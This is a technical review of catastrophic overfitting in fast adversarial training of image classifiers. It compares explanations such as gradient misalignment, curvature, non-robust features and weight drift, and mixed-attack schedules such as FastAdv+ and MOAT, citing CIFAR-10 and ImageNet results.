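A step of 16 moves every pixel value to the edge of the budget from any random start. The attack then produces the same kind of perturbation as plain FGSM, and training fails in the same way. The two collapsed models score about as well on clean images as the robust ones, so clean accuracy doesn't reveal the failure.

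### How the one-step attack stops working

FGSM finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient keeps roughly the same direction throughout the perturbation budget. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) measures this with gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

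A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 collapsed around epoch 23. Alignment began at 0.85 and was 0.95 just before the collapse. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the single step was an adequate attack. Alignment then fell to 0.05 within one epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

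The second-order formula for a sign step shows how a model can resist FGSM without being robust. Let G = ε‖g‖₁ be the gain from a full step on a linear loss, and let C = −ε²sᵀHs measure how strongly the loss curves downwards along the step. A fraction t of the FGSM step then changes the loss by approximately

tG − ½Ct²

If C is smaller than G, the full step raises the loss the most. If C is larger than 2G, the full step leaves the loss lower than on the clean image. With C = 5G, for example, the loss peaks at t = 0.2, where it is 0.1G above its clean value, and the full step leaves it 1.5G below that value.

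Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, found much the same pattern in a real network, which is not quadratic. Before the collapse, longer FGSM steps caused more errors. After it, steps of about 20% of the full length caused the most errors, and accuracy recovered as the steps grew towards full length.

Training can produce such a surface because each weight update lowers the loss only at the point where the FGSM step ends. Making the model robust achieves that, but so does curving the loss surface so that the step ends where the loss is low. The perturbed images are then no harder than clean ones, so nothing in the training pushes the model back towards robustness. This is a form of gradient masking, and PGD can usually still find the harmful perturbations that FGSM misses.

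Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also tracked a collapse batch by batch (196 batches per epoch). The model stayed robust for the first 140 batches. Over the next 250 or so, PGD-10 accuracy fell to zero and the decision boundary moved closer to the clean images. FGSM steps of every length lost their effect, so the FGSM direction itself had failed. The overshooting came only afterwards, when the gradients grew sharply and the 20% step became more harmful than the full one.

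The collapse can also happen without FGSM's fixed step length. The same researchers trained a model with one step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary and adjusts its step length to each image. Robustness still fell gradually to zero between about epochs 36 and 65. In this case, the perturbations shrank until they no longer did any harm.

### Why a random start delays the collapse

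Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by varying the size of the changes, since a model trained on plain FGSM might learn to resist only changes of exactly ε. In support, they found that PGD attacks on a collapsed model changed more pixel values by amounts between zero and ε than attacks on a robust model did.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this idea by altering PGD-10 training so that every value ended at the edge of the budget. These models reached 50.64% accuracy under PGD, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Perturbations at the edge are therefore enough, as long as several gradient steps determine which edge each value goes to.

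Their own explanation is that a random start shortens the perturbation. For a step of size α and an image with d pixel values, the root-mean-square length is

√d · √( −α³/(6ε) + α²/2 + ε²/3 )

With ε = 8 and α = 10, this comes to about 7.1√d, compared with 8√d for plain FGSM. The linear approximation is more accurate for shorter perturbations. In runs with early stopping, plain FGSM with a step of 7 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% for random-start FGSM and well above the 36.35% for plain FGSM with a step of 8.

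Perturbation length can't be the whole explanation, however, because noise can stabilise training without shortening the perturbation. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli took a full step of ε from a random start and left out the final clipping. If the start is independent of the gradient's sign, these perturbations have a root-mean-square size of about 1.15ε per pixel value, which is larger than plain FGSM's. Yet training stayed stable up to a budget of 11/255, compared with 8/255 with clipping, and accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) reports that adding noise to the image itself also prevents collapse, and attributes this to a more linear loss around the image rather than to more varied training data.

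A random start also helps a model recover. Li and colleagues measured robustness every ten batches during random-start FGSM training and found that even a run that looked successful had briefly lost its robustness, then regained it within a few batches. They reason that a random start sometimes lands where the gradient still points to a harmful perturbation, and that training on it undoes the masking. The model also recovered when they replaced the random start with a few batches of PGD training after each collapse, but it collapsed more often.

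Recovery by chance eventually fails. Li and colleagues trained 25 models with random-start FGSM on the 100-epoch step-wise schedule they used for PGD. They stopped each run when it collapsed, and none got past epoch 70. Runs that ended before the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 50, were less robust than a 30-epoch run with a cyclic learning rate. Runs that continued past the cut were consistently more robust than it was, so the collapse took away a benefit of longer training. The researchers suspect that small learning rates make it easier for a model to overfit to the attack.

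Training with a random start also fails when the perturbation budget is too large. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's CIFAR-10 experiments, the random start raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the final models had 0% robust accuracy. On ImageNet at 6/255, the random-start run collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had too little computing power to repeat the ImageNet runs, so this reversal may be due to chance.

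### Local linearity and a single filter

Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the change in the network that causes the loss of local linearity, and so makes FGSM fail. They used a network small enough to inspect, with one convolutional layer and four filters, and it also collapsed under FGSM training at a budget of 10/255. One filter had turned into a kind of edge detector that amplifies pixel-level noise. On clean images, its outputs were mostly negative, and the network sets negative outputs to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of the outputs positive, which switched on parts of the network that had contributed nothing to the gradient before. Setting this filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, its value before the collapse.

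This is strong evidence that non-linearity is the immediate cause of the collapse. In deep networks, though, the pair could not find individual filters responsible for it. They also do not explain why training would make a network so non-linear after many stable epochs.

### A shortcut through easy features

Non-robust features in the data may cause the collapse. These are patterns that help to predict the label but that an attacker can erase or reverse within the budget. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* by adding to every CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern that depended only on the image's class. At budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, FGSM training was stable on the original images but collapsed once the added pattern was about as strong as the budget.

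Much weaker and much stronger patterns did no harm. The model did not use the weak ones, and the strong ones were robust enough for it to classify the images from the pattern alone. At intermediate strength, a robust model has to combine the pattern with the content of the photograph.

To see which information the models used, the researchers also tested them on images without the pattern and on images with another class's pattern. A PGD-trained model used both the pattern and the photograph. An FGSM-trained model also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8. After that, it relied only on the pattern, like a model trained without any attack.

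Curvature links this change to the failure of FGSM. It rose steeply under both kinds of training before epoch 8, then levelled off under PGD but shot up under FGSM, ending 100 times higher. When the group removed every component of the photographs that overlapped with the patterns, curvature stayed low and no run collapsed. They conclude that a network becomes more non-linear to combine the two kinds of feature. The added curvature then breaks FGSM, and the network can drop the features that are harder to learn.

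Because the researchers altered only the images, the experiment shows that features of the data can trigger a collapse. The evidence from unaltered CIFAR-10 is less direct. At 8/255, curvature changes in the same way, and removing fine detail from the images raised the robust accuracy of FGSM training from 0.0% to 47.0%, close to the 49.7% for PGD. At 16/255, removing the same detail did not prevent the collapse, so fine detail cannot be the only trigger.

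In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) scored how much a model relies on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. In multi-step training, the score fell from 25.6 at the best epoch to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. After a collapse in one-step training, the score fell to 2.1. This fits the idea that the model loses useful features, but it doesn't show whether that loss comes before or after the collapse. They computed the score on attacked images, and a model that misclassifies nearly all of them might score low for that reason alone.

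### A backdoor-like pathway

A backdoor planted in a model makes it predict a particular class when an image contains a trigger pattern, but leaves its predictions on other images normal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* that the FGSM perturbation becomes a trigger for the correct class. The idea resembles label leaking.

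Some of their results fit this well. On CIFAR-100 with a budget of 16/255, a collapsed ResNet-18 classified 47.41% of FGSM images correctly, but only 39.40% of clean images and no PGD-10 images. The researchers then kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and penalised perturbations that resembled their class average. On CIFAR-10 at the same budget, this penalty prevented the collapse, and the final model had 33.99% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of 0.00%. Collapsed models also contained weights unusually far from their layer's average, and penalising these outliers also prevented the collapse.

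They also found that perturbations for different classes were distinct in a stable model but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. This is harder to reconcile with a class-specific trigger, since a strong trigger for each class should make the perturbations easy to tell apart after the collapse. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is weak and is only a small part of the perturbation. The success of the penalties doesn't settle the matter, since they may also stabilise training in other ways. One epoch of training on clean images could likewise return a collapsed model to a stable state, but the collapse tended to recur.

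### Weight drift

Other researchers have looked for the cause in how the weights change. Because FGSM ignores the gradient's size, a tiny change in a gradient entry from positive to negative moves a pixel value by 2ε. Golgooni, Saberi and colleagues (2021), in *ZeroGrad*, argue that such flips cause abrupt changes in the attack and very large weight updates. The convolutional weights they tracked changed most in the epoch of the collapse, and ignoring the smallest 35% of gradient entries prevented the collapse. But comparing weights once per epoch cannot show whether the large change came before or after the loss of robustness.

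In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) took measurements at much shorter intervals, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255 and saving the model and a running average of its weights every 100 batches. Three such runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. The table shows the 100 batches in which one of them lost most of its robustness.

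| Measure | Current weights before | Current weights after | Averaged weights throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between one-step and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

In a run saved every 25 batches, the steep part of the fall lasted 75 batches. The cosine had already declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over the preceding 200 to 300 batches, which agrees with Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's finding that the attack direction fails first. About 16% of the images that had been robust failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and these early failures tended to be images that the healthy model had classified by a narrow margin.

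Pan then tested models along the straight line from the averaged weights w̄ to the current weights w, at w̄ + a(w − w̄) for values of a from 0 to 1. Along each path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level. On the paths that ended at collapsed weights, robustness fell by 69% to 77%, mostly in the later part. Pan concludes that the training loss does almost nothing to prevent this movement. Random noise in the updates can then move the weights away from the average, while averaging cancels much of the noise.

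This is compatible with the large weight changes that Golgooni and colleagues saw, since weights can move far in a direction that barely affects the loss. It fits less well with the idea of a shortcut, because the collapsed weights had no lower training loss than the averaged ones. However, part of the flatness may come from Pan's use of label smoothing, which trains the model toward less than full confidence in the correct class. At Pan's setting, even a perfect classifier has a loss above 1.4, compared with 2.3 for random guessing. A large change in accuracy may therefore come with only a small percentage change in the loss.

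Noise alone can't explain why plain FGSM training collapses. Pan acknowledges that the drift in these runs has a steady bias that eventually moves the averaged weights too, and resetting the weights to their average did not save the runs. Of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed in an earlier benchmark, four had averaged weights that collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later, and seven had averaged weights that stayed robust to the end. In all nine CIFAR-100 runs with usable records, the averaged weights collapsed within 29 epochs. Pan's measurements therefore better explain why training doesn't reverse the drift than what starts it. Experiments by Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest a plausible source for the bias, but no one has yet measured both effects in the same run.

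### How a collapse can escape notice

A rise in clean accuracy can be a sign of collapse. Clean accuracy also improves in healthy training, but Pan's model gained seven points and lost three-quarters of its robustness in the same 100 batches. A gain like this is expected once the attack has stopped working and the model is training on nearly clean data. If clean accuracy and FGSM accuracy both jump, the model needs testing with a stronger attack.

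That attack must be strong enough to get past the masking. As Pan's model collapsed, its accuracy under PGD-3 with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, even though PGD-10 defeated it. Pan attributes this to short attacks stalling on a flat part of the loss surface that longer ones get across. Wong and colleagues had recommended checking one batch of training images with five-step PGD after each epoch for a sudden drop in accuracy. That check worked in their runs, but Pan's result suggests that using fewer steps is risky.

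Longer attacks can also miss a collapse. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added class patterns to ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, PGD found no harmful perturbations for the collapsed models, but AutoAttack did. Pan saw a similar failure with a more elaborate one-step method. One collapsed model kept 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images, but on the test images it reached only 25.6% under PGD-50 and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy was 92.6%, compared with about 80% for models trained with the same method that had not collapsed.

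### When multi-step training collapses too

Using more than one step does not guarantee stability. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, with perturbation budgets up to 16/255, PGD-2 and "free" adversarial training also collapsed, though at larger budgets than plain FGSM. PGD with more steps is much safer. At 16/255, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured 29.2% robust accuracy after PGD training and 0.0% after FGSM training.

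Step length may explain part of the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion set each PGD-2 step to half the budget, so with a budget of 16/255 each step was 8/255 long, already too long for stable training with plain FGSM. Their PGD-10 steps were a fifth of the budget, or 3.2/255, well within the range where a single linear step works.

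## Can occasional multi-step attacks keep one-step training from collapsing?

PGD with short steps keeps training stable at the usual budget of 8/255, but PGD-10 needs 11 forward-backward passes per batch, whereas FGSM needs two. Two methods try to get the same stability by using PGD only part of the time. FastAdv+, from Li and colleagues, trains on random-start FGSM and switches to PGD for a few batches when the model loses robustness. Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training (MOAT), from Wang, Song and colleagues, rotates between clean images, FGSM and PGD on a fixed timetable. In the published experiments, models trained with either method stayed robust on training schedules where models trained with random-start FGSM did not.

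### FastAdv+: repairing a collapse

FastAdv+ works as follows:

1. Train on random-start FGSM for 20 batches.
2. Pick a random batch of held-out images, attack it with PGD and record the accuracy.
3. If the accuracy is more than ten percentage points lower than at the previous check, train the next 20 batches on PGD-10. Otherwise, continue with random-start FGSM.
4. Check again after those 20 batches, and repeat until training ends.

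Wong and colleagues had used a similar check once per epoch and stopped training when it revealed a collapse. FastAdv+ checks almost 20 times per epoch and continues training after a repair. Pan found that measurements taken once per epoch show no consistent sign of an approaching collapse, so frequent checks are useful.

FastAdv+ grew out of the discovery that random-start FGSM often loses its robustness briefly and then recovers by chance. To test whether recovery alone is enough, Li and colleagues removed the random start and used PGD to restore robustness after each collapse. They used the 100-epoch step-wise schedule from their PGD training. Random-start FGSM without PGD collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches, or roughly 38 epochs. Plain FGSM with PGD collapsed several times but recovered each time and stayed robust. Combining the random start with PGD made collapses much rarer.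 The random start is therefore not essential, but FastAdv+ keeps it because it reduces the number of PGD batches.

A repair of 20 batches takes 220 forward-backward passes instead of 40, so the method stays cheap only if repairs are rare. Some of them are probably false alarms. Suppose that the held-out batch contains 128 images, like the training batches, and that the model's true robust accuracy is steady at 45%. The difference between two checks then has a standard deviation of

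√(2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 128) ≈ 0.062

A drop of more than 0.1 would occur by chance in about 1 in 20 checks, so about 5% of training batches would use PGD-10 even if the model never collapsed. This would raise the average number of passes per batch from 2 to about 2.5.

The rule could also miss a gradual collapse. Pan's model lost 33 points of PGD accuracy over 100 batches. If that loss were spread evenly, each check would show a drop of less than seven points, too small to start a repair. If a repair fails, the next check compares one low score with another, so the rule as written returns to FGSM anyway. Li and colleagues did not report either problem, but a rule that compared each score with an average over a longer period would be safer.

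### Is the repaired model really robust?

A model that recovers during PGD training might have learned to resist only PGD, so Li and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model with four attacks immediately after a repair. Its accuracy was 40.22% under PGD-10, 39.41% under PGD-50 with ten restarts, 41.05% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, and 38.68% under the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. These scores differ by less than three points, which is good evidence that a few PGD batches restore real robustness.

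Li and colleagues tested their final models only with PGD-50, not the full AutoAttack set. AutoAttack could give much lower accuracy, as results from Zhao and colleagues show. They repaired collapsed models with clean images instead of PGD, at a budget of 16/255. The resulting CIFAR-10 models had 34.35% accuracy under PGD-10, 21.75% under PGD-50 and 15.11% under AutoAttack. The gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack may well be smaller at 8/255, but there is no AutoAttack score for FastAdv+ to confirm this.

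### What FastAdv+ gains

The table gives accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts, averaged over five runs, and training time in minutes. Training and evaluation used a maximum perturbation of 8/255 for every model.

| Dataset and network | Random-start FGSM | FastAdv+ | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 46.14% (12) | 48.43% (28) | 51.74% (166) |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 46.36% (82) | 51.01% (143) | 54.10% (998) |
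| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet-34-10 | 27.50% (104) | 28.61% (185) | 26.60% (1,014) |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 19.96% (195) | 20.05% (331) | 21.62% (2,100) |

On the smaller CIFAR-10 network, FastAdv+ closed about two-fifths of the gap in robust accuracy between random-start FGSM and PGD, and took about a sixth as long as PGD. All three methods had clean accuracy between 83.4% and 83.6%. On the larger network, FastAdv+ closed three-fifths of the gap. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it gained only 0.09 points over random-start FGSM, which is no more than the variation between runs.

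The CIFAR-100 result is odd because even random-start FGSM beat PGD in robustness. A poorly tuned PGD baseline is a more likely explanation than a weaker attack training a more robust model. FastAdv+ more clearly improved clean accuracy, which rose from 55.71% with random-start FGSM to 60.57%, close to the 61.92% for PGD.

These comparisons change the learning-rate schedule as well as the attack. Random-start FGSM ran for 30 epochs with a cyclic schedule, while FastAdv+ used the longer step-wise schedule with early stopping. At the speed of the 30-epoch runs, 28 minutes is enough for about 69 epochs. Much of the gain probably comes from this longer training, since even unrepaired runs beat the 30-epoch model if they got past the first learning-rate cut before collapsing. Repairs let training get past that cut reliably. A comparison between FastAdv+ and the best checkpoint of an unrepaired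 run on the same schedule would be needed to measure the repairs' value separately.

### MOAT: a fixed rotation

MOAT does not wait for a collapse. Wang, Song and colleagues had trained models on FGSM, PGD-2, PGD-4 and PGD-8 at 8/255, and only the FGSM models collapsed. They reasoned that regular doses of PGD, even with two steps, might be enough to protect one-step training. MOAT repeats a cycle of three epochs:

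1. In the clean epoch, the model trains on mixup images. Mixup blends two training images in random proportions and blends their labels in the same proportions.
2. In the one-step epoch, it trains on random-start FGSM with a step of 1.25ε.
3. In the multi-step epoch, it trains on PGD-K from a random start. Each step is ε/4 or ε/K, whichever is longer.

Training always ends with a multi-step epoch, so the finished model has just trained on the strongest attack. With one pass for a clean batch, two for FGSM and K + 1 for PGD-K, the average over a cycle is

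(1 + 2 + K + 1) / 3 = (K + 4) / 3

MOAT averages two passes per batch with K = 2, the same as FGSM, and three with K = 5, the same as PGD-2. The clean epochs offset much of the computation that PGD adds. If the method alternated only between FGSM and PGD-K, it would average (K + 3)/2 passes per batch, and an average of three would allow a K of only 3.

IMOAT, a variant of MOAT, raises K during training, on the theory that a more robust model needs a stronger attack to keep improving. It splits training into three equal phases and uses a larger K in each. The 2-5-8 version uses PGD-2 in the multi-step epochs of the first phase, PGD-5 in the second and PGD-8 in the third. Its average K is 5, so it takes as much computation as MOAT with K fixed at 5. The 1-2-3 version takes as much as MOAT with K fixed at 2. In its first phase, even the "multi-step" epochs use a single step of length ε, so a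 third of the training includes no multi-step attack.

### MOAT's results under two learning-rate schedules

Wang, Song and colleagues trained MOAT and their PGD-2 and PGD-7 baselines with the same network and learning-rate schedules, using 60 epochs for the cyclic schedule and 200 for the step-wise one. The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| Method | Passes per batch | CIFAR-10, cyclic | CIFAR-10, step-wise | CIFAR-100, cyclic | CIFAR-100, step-wise |
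|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOAT, K = 2 | 2 | 87.33% / 41.36% | 87.61% / 32.57% | 63.82% / 20.34% | 61.96% / 14.44% |
| IMOAT, 1-2-3 | 2 | 87.38% / 42.37% | 87.63% / 32.72% | 63.70% / 20.91% | 62.11% / 14.06% |
| MOAT, K = 5 | 3 | 86.23% / 43.71% | 86.81% / 35.53% | 62.64% / 21.69% | 61.19% / 15.07% |
| IMOAT, 2-5-8 | 3 | 84.79% / 45.68% | 86.76% / 36.19% | 61.47% / 23.28% | 61.51% / 15.72% |
| PGD-2 | 3 | 87.72% / 41.87% | 85.96% / 33.61% | 62.14% / 20.40% | 57.97% / 14.42% |
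| PGD-7 | 8 | 84.76% / 46.88% | 83.35% / 37.89% | 58.88% / 23.40% | 55.66% / 17.04% |

Random-start FGSM collapsed to 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack in all four settings. MOAT with K = 2 took almost the same time and came within about a point of PGD-2, which needs 50% more passes. The 2-5-8 variant was the best mixed schedule. On CIFAR-10 with the cyclic schedule, it reached 45.68% in 183 minutes, compared with 46.88% in 464 minutes for PGD-7. On CIFAR-100, it came within 0.12 points of PGD-7, and its clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher.

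Raising K during training helped more with stronger attacks. The 2-5-8 variant beat K = 5 in all four settings, by 0.7 to 2.0 points. The 1-2-3 variant gained at most a point over K = 2 and lost 0.4 points in one setting. Wang, Song and colleagues did not report variation between runs, so differences this small may be due to chance.

The learning-rate schedule had a larger effect than the choice of mixture. On CIFAR-10, every method in the table scored 8.2 to 9.7 points higher with the cyclic schedule than with the step-wise one, while the four mixtures differed by at most 4.3 points under the same schedule. On CIFAR-100, the cyclic schedule raised scores by 5.9 to 7.6 points, and the mixtures differed by at most 2.9. The cyclic runs also took less than a third as long as the step-wise runs.

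Step-wise schedules may still work well for one-step or mixed training. FastAdv+ benefited from one, but it ran for at most 100 epochs and used early stopping. Wang, Song and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, and their score of 0.00% for random-start FGSM indicates that they tested the final weights instead of the best checkpoint. Robust overfitting therefore probably lowered many of their step-wise results. Early stopping could have changed the comparison between the schedules, and perhaps the ranking of the methods.

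### How strong were the baselines?

Random-start FGSM collapsed in every run by Wang, Song and colleagues, so any stable method looked far better. Shorter runs often don't collapse. Li and colleagues used the same type of network, budget and test attack on CIFAR-10, which allows a rough comparison. The table counts forward-backward passes over the whole training set, with the count for FastAdv+ estimated from its running time.

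| Method | Total passes | Clean accuracy | PGD-50, ten restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM, 30 epochs | 60 | 83.41% | 46.14% |
| MOAT, K = 2 | 120 | 87.33% | 43.46% |
| FastAdv+ | about 138 | 83.54% | 48.43% |
| MOAT, K = 5 | 180 | 86.23% | 46.12% |
| IMOAT, 2-5-8 | 180 | 84.79% | 48.97% |

A successful short run of random-start FGSM therefore produced a model that was more robust than MOAT with K = 2, using half the computation, and as robust as MOAT with K = 5, using a third. MOAT's models had clean accuracy about three to four points higher. FastAdv+ and the 2-5-8 variant were about equally robust. Training times in minutes are less useful here because the two groups used different graphics cards and Li and colleagues used half-precision arithmetic, which is faster. Wang, Song and colleagues cited FastAdv+ but did not include it in their experiments, so no direct comparison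 shows which method is better.

Under PGD-50, the 2-5-8 variant tied with PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 (48.97% and 48.95%) and beat it on CIFAR-100 (26.42% and 25.66%), but under AutoAttack it was behind on both datasets. PGD-50 therefore overstated the robustness of this mixed schedule a little more than that of PGD-7 training, and a tie under PGD-50 between FastAdv+ and another method might not hold under AutoAttack.

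The PGD-2 baseline may also have been weak. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021) reports 44.47% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the best checkpoint of a PGD-2 run, 2.6 points higher than Wang, Song and colleagues measured. That is higher than MOAT with K = 5 but 1.2 points below the 2-5-8 variant. The training recipes differ, so the comparison can't show which method is better, but it suggests tuning PGD-2 could recover most of the advantage of mixing with the same compute per batch.

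### Does the clean epoch do some of the work?

MOAT adds both clean training and PGD, so its results can't isolate the effect of mixing the two attacks. The clean epochs probably explain part of its high clean accuracy. With the step-wise schedule on CIFAR-100, for example, MOAT with K = 2 had the same AutoAttack accuracy as PGD-2, but its clean accuracy was four points higher.

The type of clean image also affects robustness. Wang, Song and colleagues tried ordinary images, mixup images and images from CutMix, a related method that combines pairs of images. On both datasets, ordinary images produced the least robust models, while mixup and CutMix did about equally well. The researchers think a model with better clean accuracy helps later epochs find stronger adversarial examples. Mixup and CutMix could also help by reducing overfitting, in which case their benefit would have little to do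 with the attacks.

Clean training may prevent some collapses. In Zhao and colleagues' repair experiment, all three runs with an epoch of clean training ended with robust models, while all three runs without it ended at 0.00% accuracy under PGD. Such repairs tend not to last, but MOAT repeats its clean epoch every three epochs, so its FGSM training never runs for more than one epoch without a break.

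Wang, Song and colleagues varied only the type of clean image and the value of K in their ablations. They did not test a rotation of clean and FGSM epochs without PGD, which would show how much protection comes from the clean images. They also did not test a rotation of FGSM and PGD epochs without clean epochs, which would isolate the effect of mixing attacks.

### What do the PGD batches contribute?

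PGD batches could protect a model by supplying harmful perturbations that FGSM no longer finds. They could also make it more robust simply because PGD is a stronger attack. FastAdv+ gives better evidence for the protective effect. It uses PGD for short periods, which were enough to restore a collapsed model even without random starts. Such a small number of PGD batches would be unlikely to make up for weak training over the rest of the run.

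The edge-only PGD training by Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggests that the protection comes from repeatedly searching for a direction, not from varying the perturbation size. But repeated gradients are not enough if the steps are too long. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, using a seven-step PGD attack to choose the starting point for a single FGSM step. Training was less stable than with a random start, and although the model sometimes regained its robustness, it eventually collapsed. With ordinary multi-step PGD, adding more steps did not prevent collapse when each step was 12/255 or longer. This fits the view that collapse happens when the linear approximation fails, because a long step can overshoot even if the attack computes its gradient at a well-chosen point. MOAT's PGD steps were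 at most 4/255 long, except for the single steps in the first phase of the 1-2-3 variant.

A collapsed model can also recover without PGD training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, used a method called FGSM-PCO, which blends each image's previous adversarial example, from an earlier epoch, with a new one-step example. If the model is confident of the correct class on the new example, the attack has probably failed, so the blend gives more weight to the old one. They let one model collapse under plain FGSM on CIFAR-10 and another under a different one-step method on Tiny ImageNet, and both recovered when training continued with FGSM-PCO.

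This supports the idea that recovery from collapse requires harmful perturbations, whatever their source. Recovery after clean training is harder to explain this way, because clean images contain no perturbations. Pausing training on the failed attack until FGSM becomes useful again may be enough. Neither kind of interruption removes the tendency to collapse, and Li and colleagues' FGSM model without random starts had to be repaired with PGD several times.

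In MOAT, PGD also provides stronger training. K = 2 was already enough to avoid a final collapse, so a larger K must help in some other way. With the cyclic schedule, raising K from 2 to 5 increased AutoAttack accuracy by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100, and lowered clean accuracy by a little over a point on each. Using more steps in constant PGD training has the same trade-off. With K = 2, a collapse could begin during an FGSM epoch and end during the following PGD epoch without affecting the final score, so we can't tell from the published accuracies whether MOAT prevents collapses or repairs them.

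### Later tests and larger budgets

Independent evidence on FastAdv+ and MOAT is scarce. Pan and Yao reimplemented more than twenty fast training methods for their 2026 benchmark, but included neither. Their results for random-start FGSM show that instability is still a problem. Even with weight averaging and the best checkpoint from each run, its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs. For PGD with weight averaging, the standard deviation was 0.15. A repair rule might reduce that variation, and could be combined with weight averaging with little overhead.

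Occasional multi-step attacks could help more at larger budgets, where stopping early loses more robustness. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% accuracy under PGD-50 for random-start FGSM training with early stopping and 30.65% for PGD-10 training. FastAdv+ and MOAT have results only at 8/255, and their settings may not work at larger budgets, particularly for MOAT with K = 2. At 16/255 its PGD steps would be 8/255 long, the same length as in the constant PGD-2 training that collapsed at large budgets.

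## Does it help to start with weak attacks and finish with strong ones?

FastAdv+ switches to PGD when robustness drops, and MOAT returns to PGD every third epoch. Other schedules use weak attacks early in training and strong ones late. In most published tests, these schedules roughly matched or slightly beat constant PGD training in a quarter to two-thirds of the time. The evidence that training should end with PGD is fairly strong, but it is much less clear what the early epochs need to contain.

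### Are early PGD steps wasted or harmful?

Li and colleagues argue for starting with weak attacks because an untrained model is so vulnerable that a weak attack fools it as well as a strong one, so extra PGD steps are wasted. Wang, Ma and colleagues go further, arguing that strong early attacks do harm because the model overfits to them before it has learned useful features.

These arguments lead to different predictions. If FGSM and PGD are equally strong early in training, replacing PGD with FGSM then saves time but should barely change the trained model. FGSM can make the model more robust only if it is weaker than PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found the two attacks almost equally strong until FGSM training collapsed, so FGSM may adequately replace PGD well beyond the first few epochs.

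The argument that strong attacks do harm early in training began with FOSC, which measures how far an attack is from a stationary point. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained a model on PGD-10 for 120 epochs and compared the FOSC scores of the training attacks at epochs 10, 60 and 100. The scores were much lower at epoch 10, so PGD was easily finding nearly stationary points. The researchers took this as a sign of overfitting to strong attacks. However, FOSC also shrinks when the gradient is small, which could equally explain low scores in a model that has learned little.

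They then tested this directly by replacing PGD with FGSM for the first 20 epochs. The final model was more robust than one trained on PGD throughout. The later PGD attacks also came closer to stationary points, with over 35% scoring below 0.1, compared with under 30% when PGD was used throughout. The change saves little computation by the usual count of forward-backward passes, since 20 epochs at two passes per batch and 100 at eleven total 1,140, compared with 1,320 for constant PGD-10.

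### A falling FOSC threshold

Wang, Ma and colleagues turned this result into a schedule that strengthens the attack gradually. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC score falls below a threshold:

cₜ = max( c_max · (1 − t/T′), 0 )

For CIFAR-10, c_max is 0.5 and T′ is 100, so the threshold starts at 0.5, falls to 0.25 by epoch 50 and is zero for the last 20 epochs. In those epochs, practically every image receives all ten steps.

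Qi-Zhi Cai and colleagues proposed a simpler curriculum in 2018, which adds PGD steps as training proceeds. According to *Ignition Phase* (2025), the method strengthens the attack when validation accuracy has stopped improving for a set number of epochs, then resumes training from the best weights of that period. Testing robustness after every epoch adds computation. Wang, Ma and colleagues object that the number of steps is an unreliable measure of attack strength, because they found that attacks with the same number of steps had widely varying FOSC scores.

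The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255. The Carlini-Wagner column is for an attack that maximises a loss other than the usual cross-entropy.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer network | Constant PGD-10 | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer network | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
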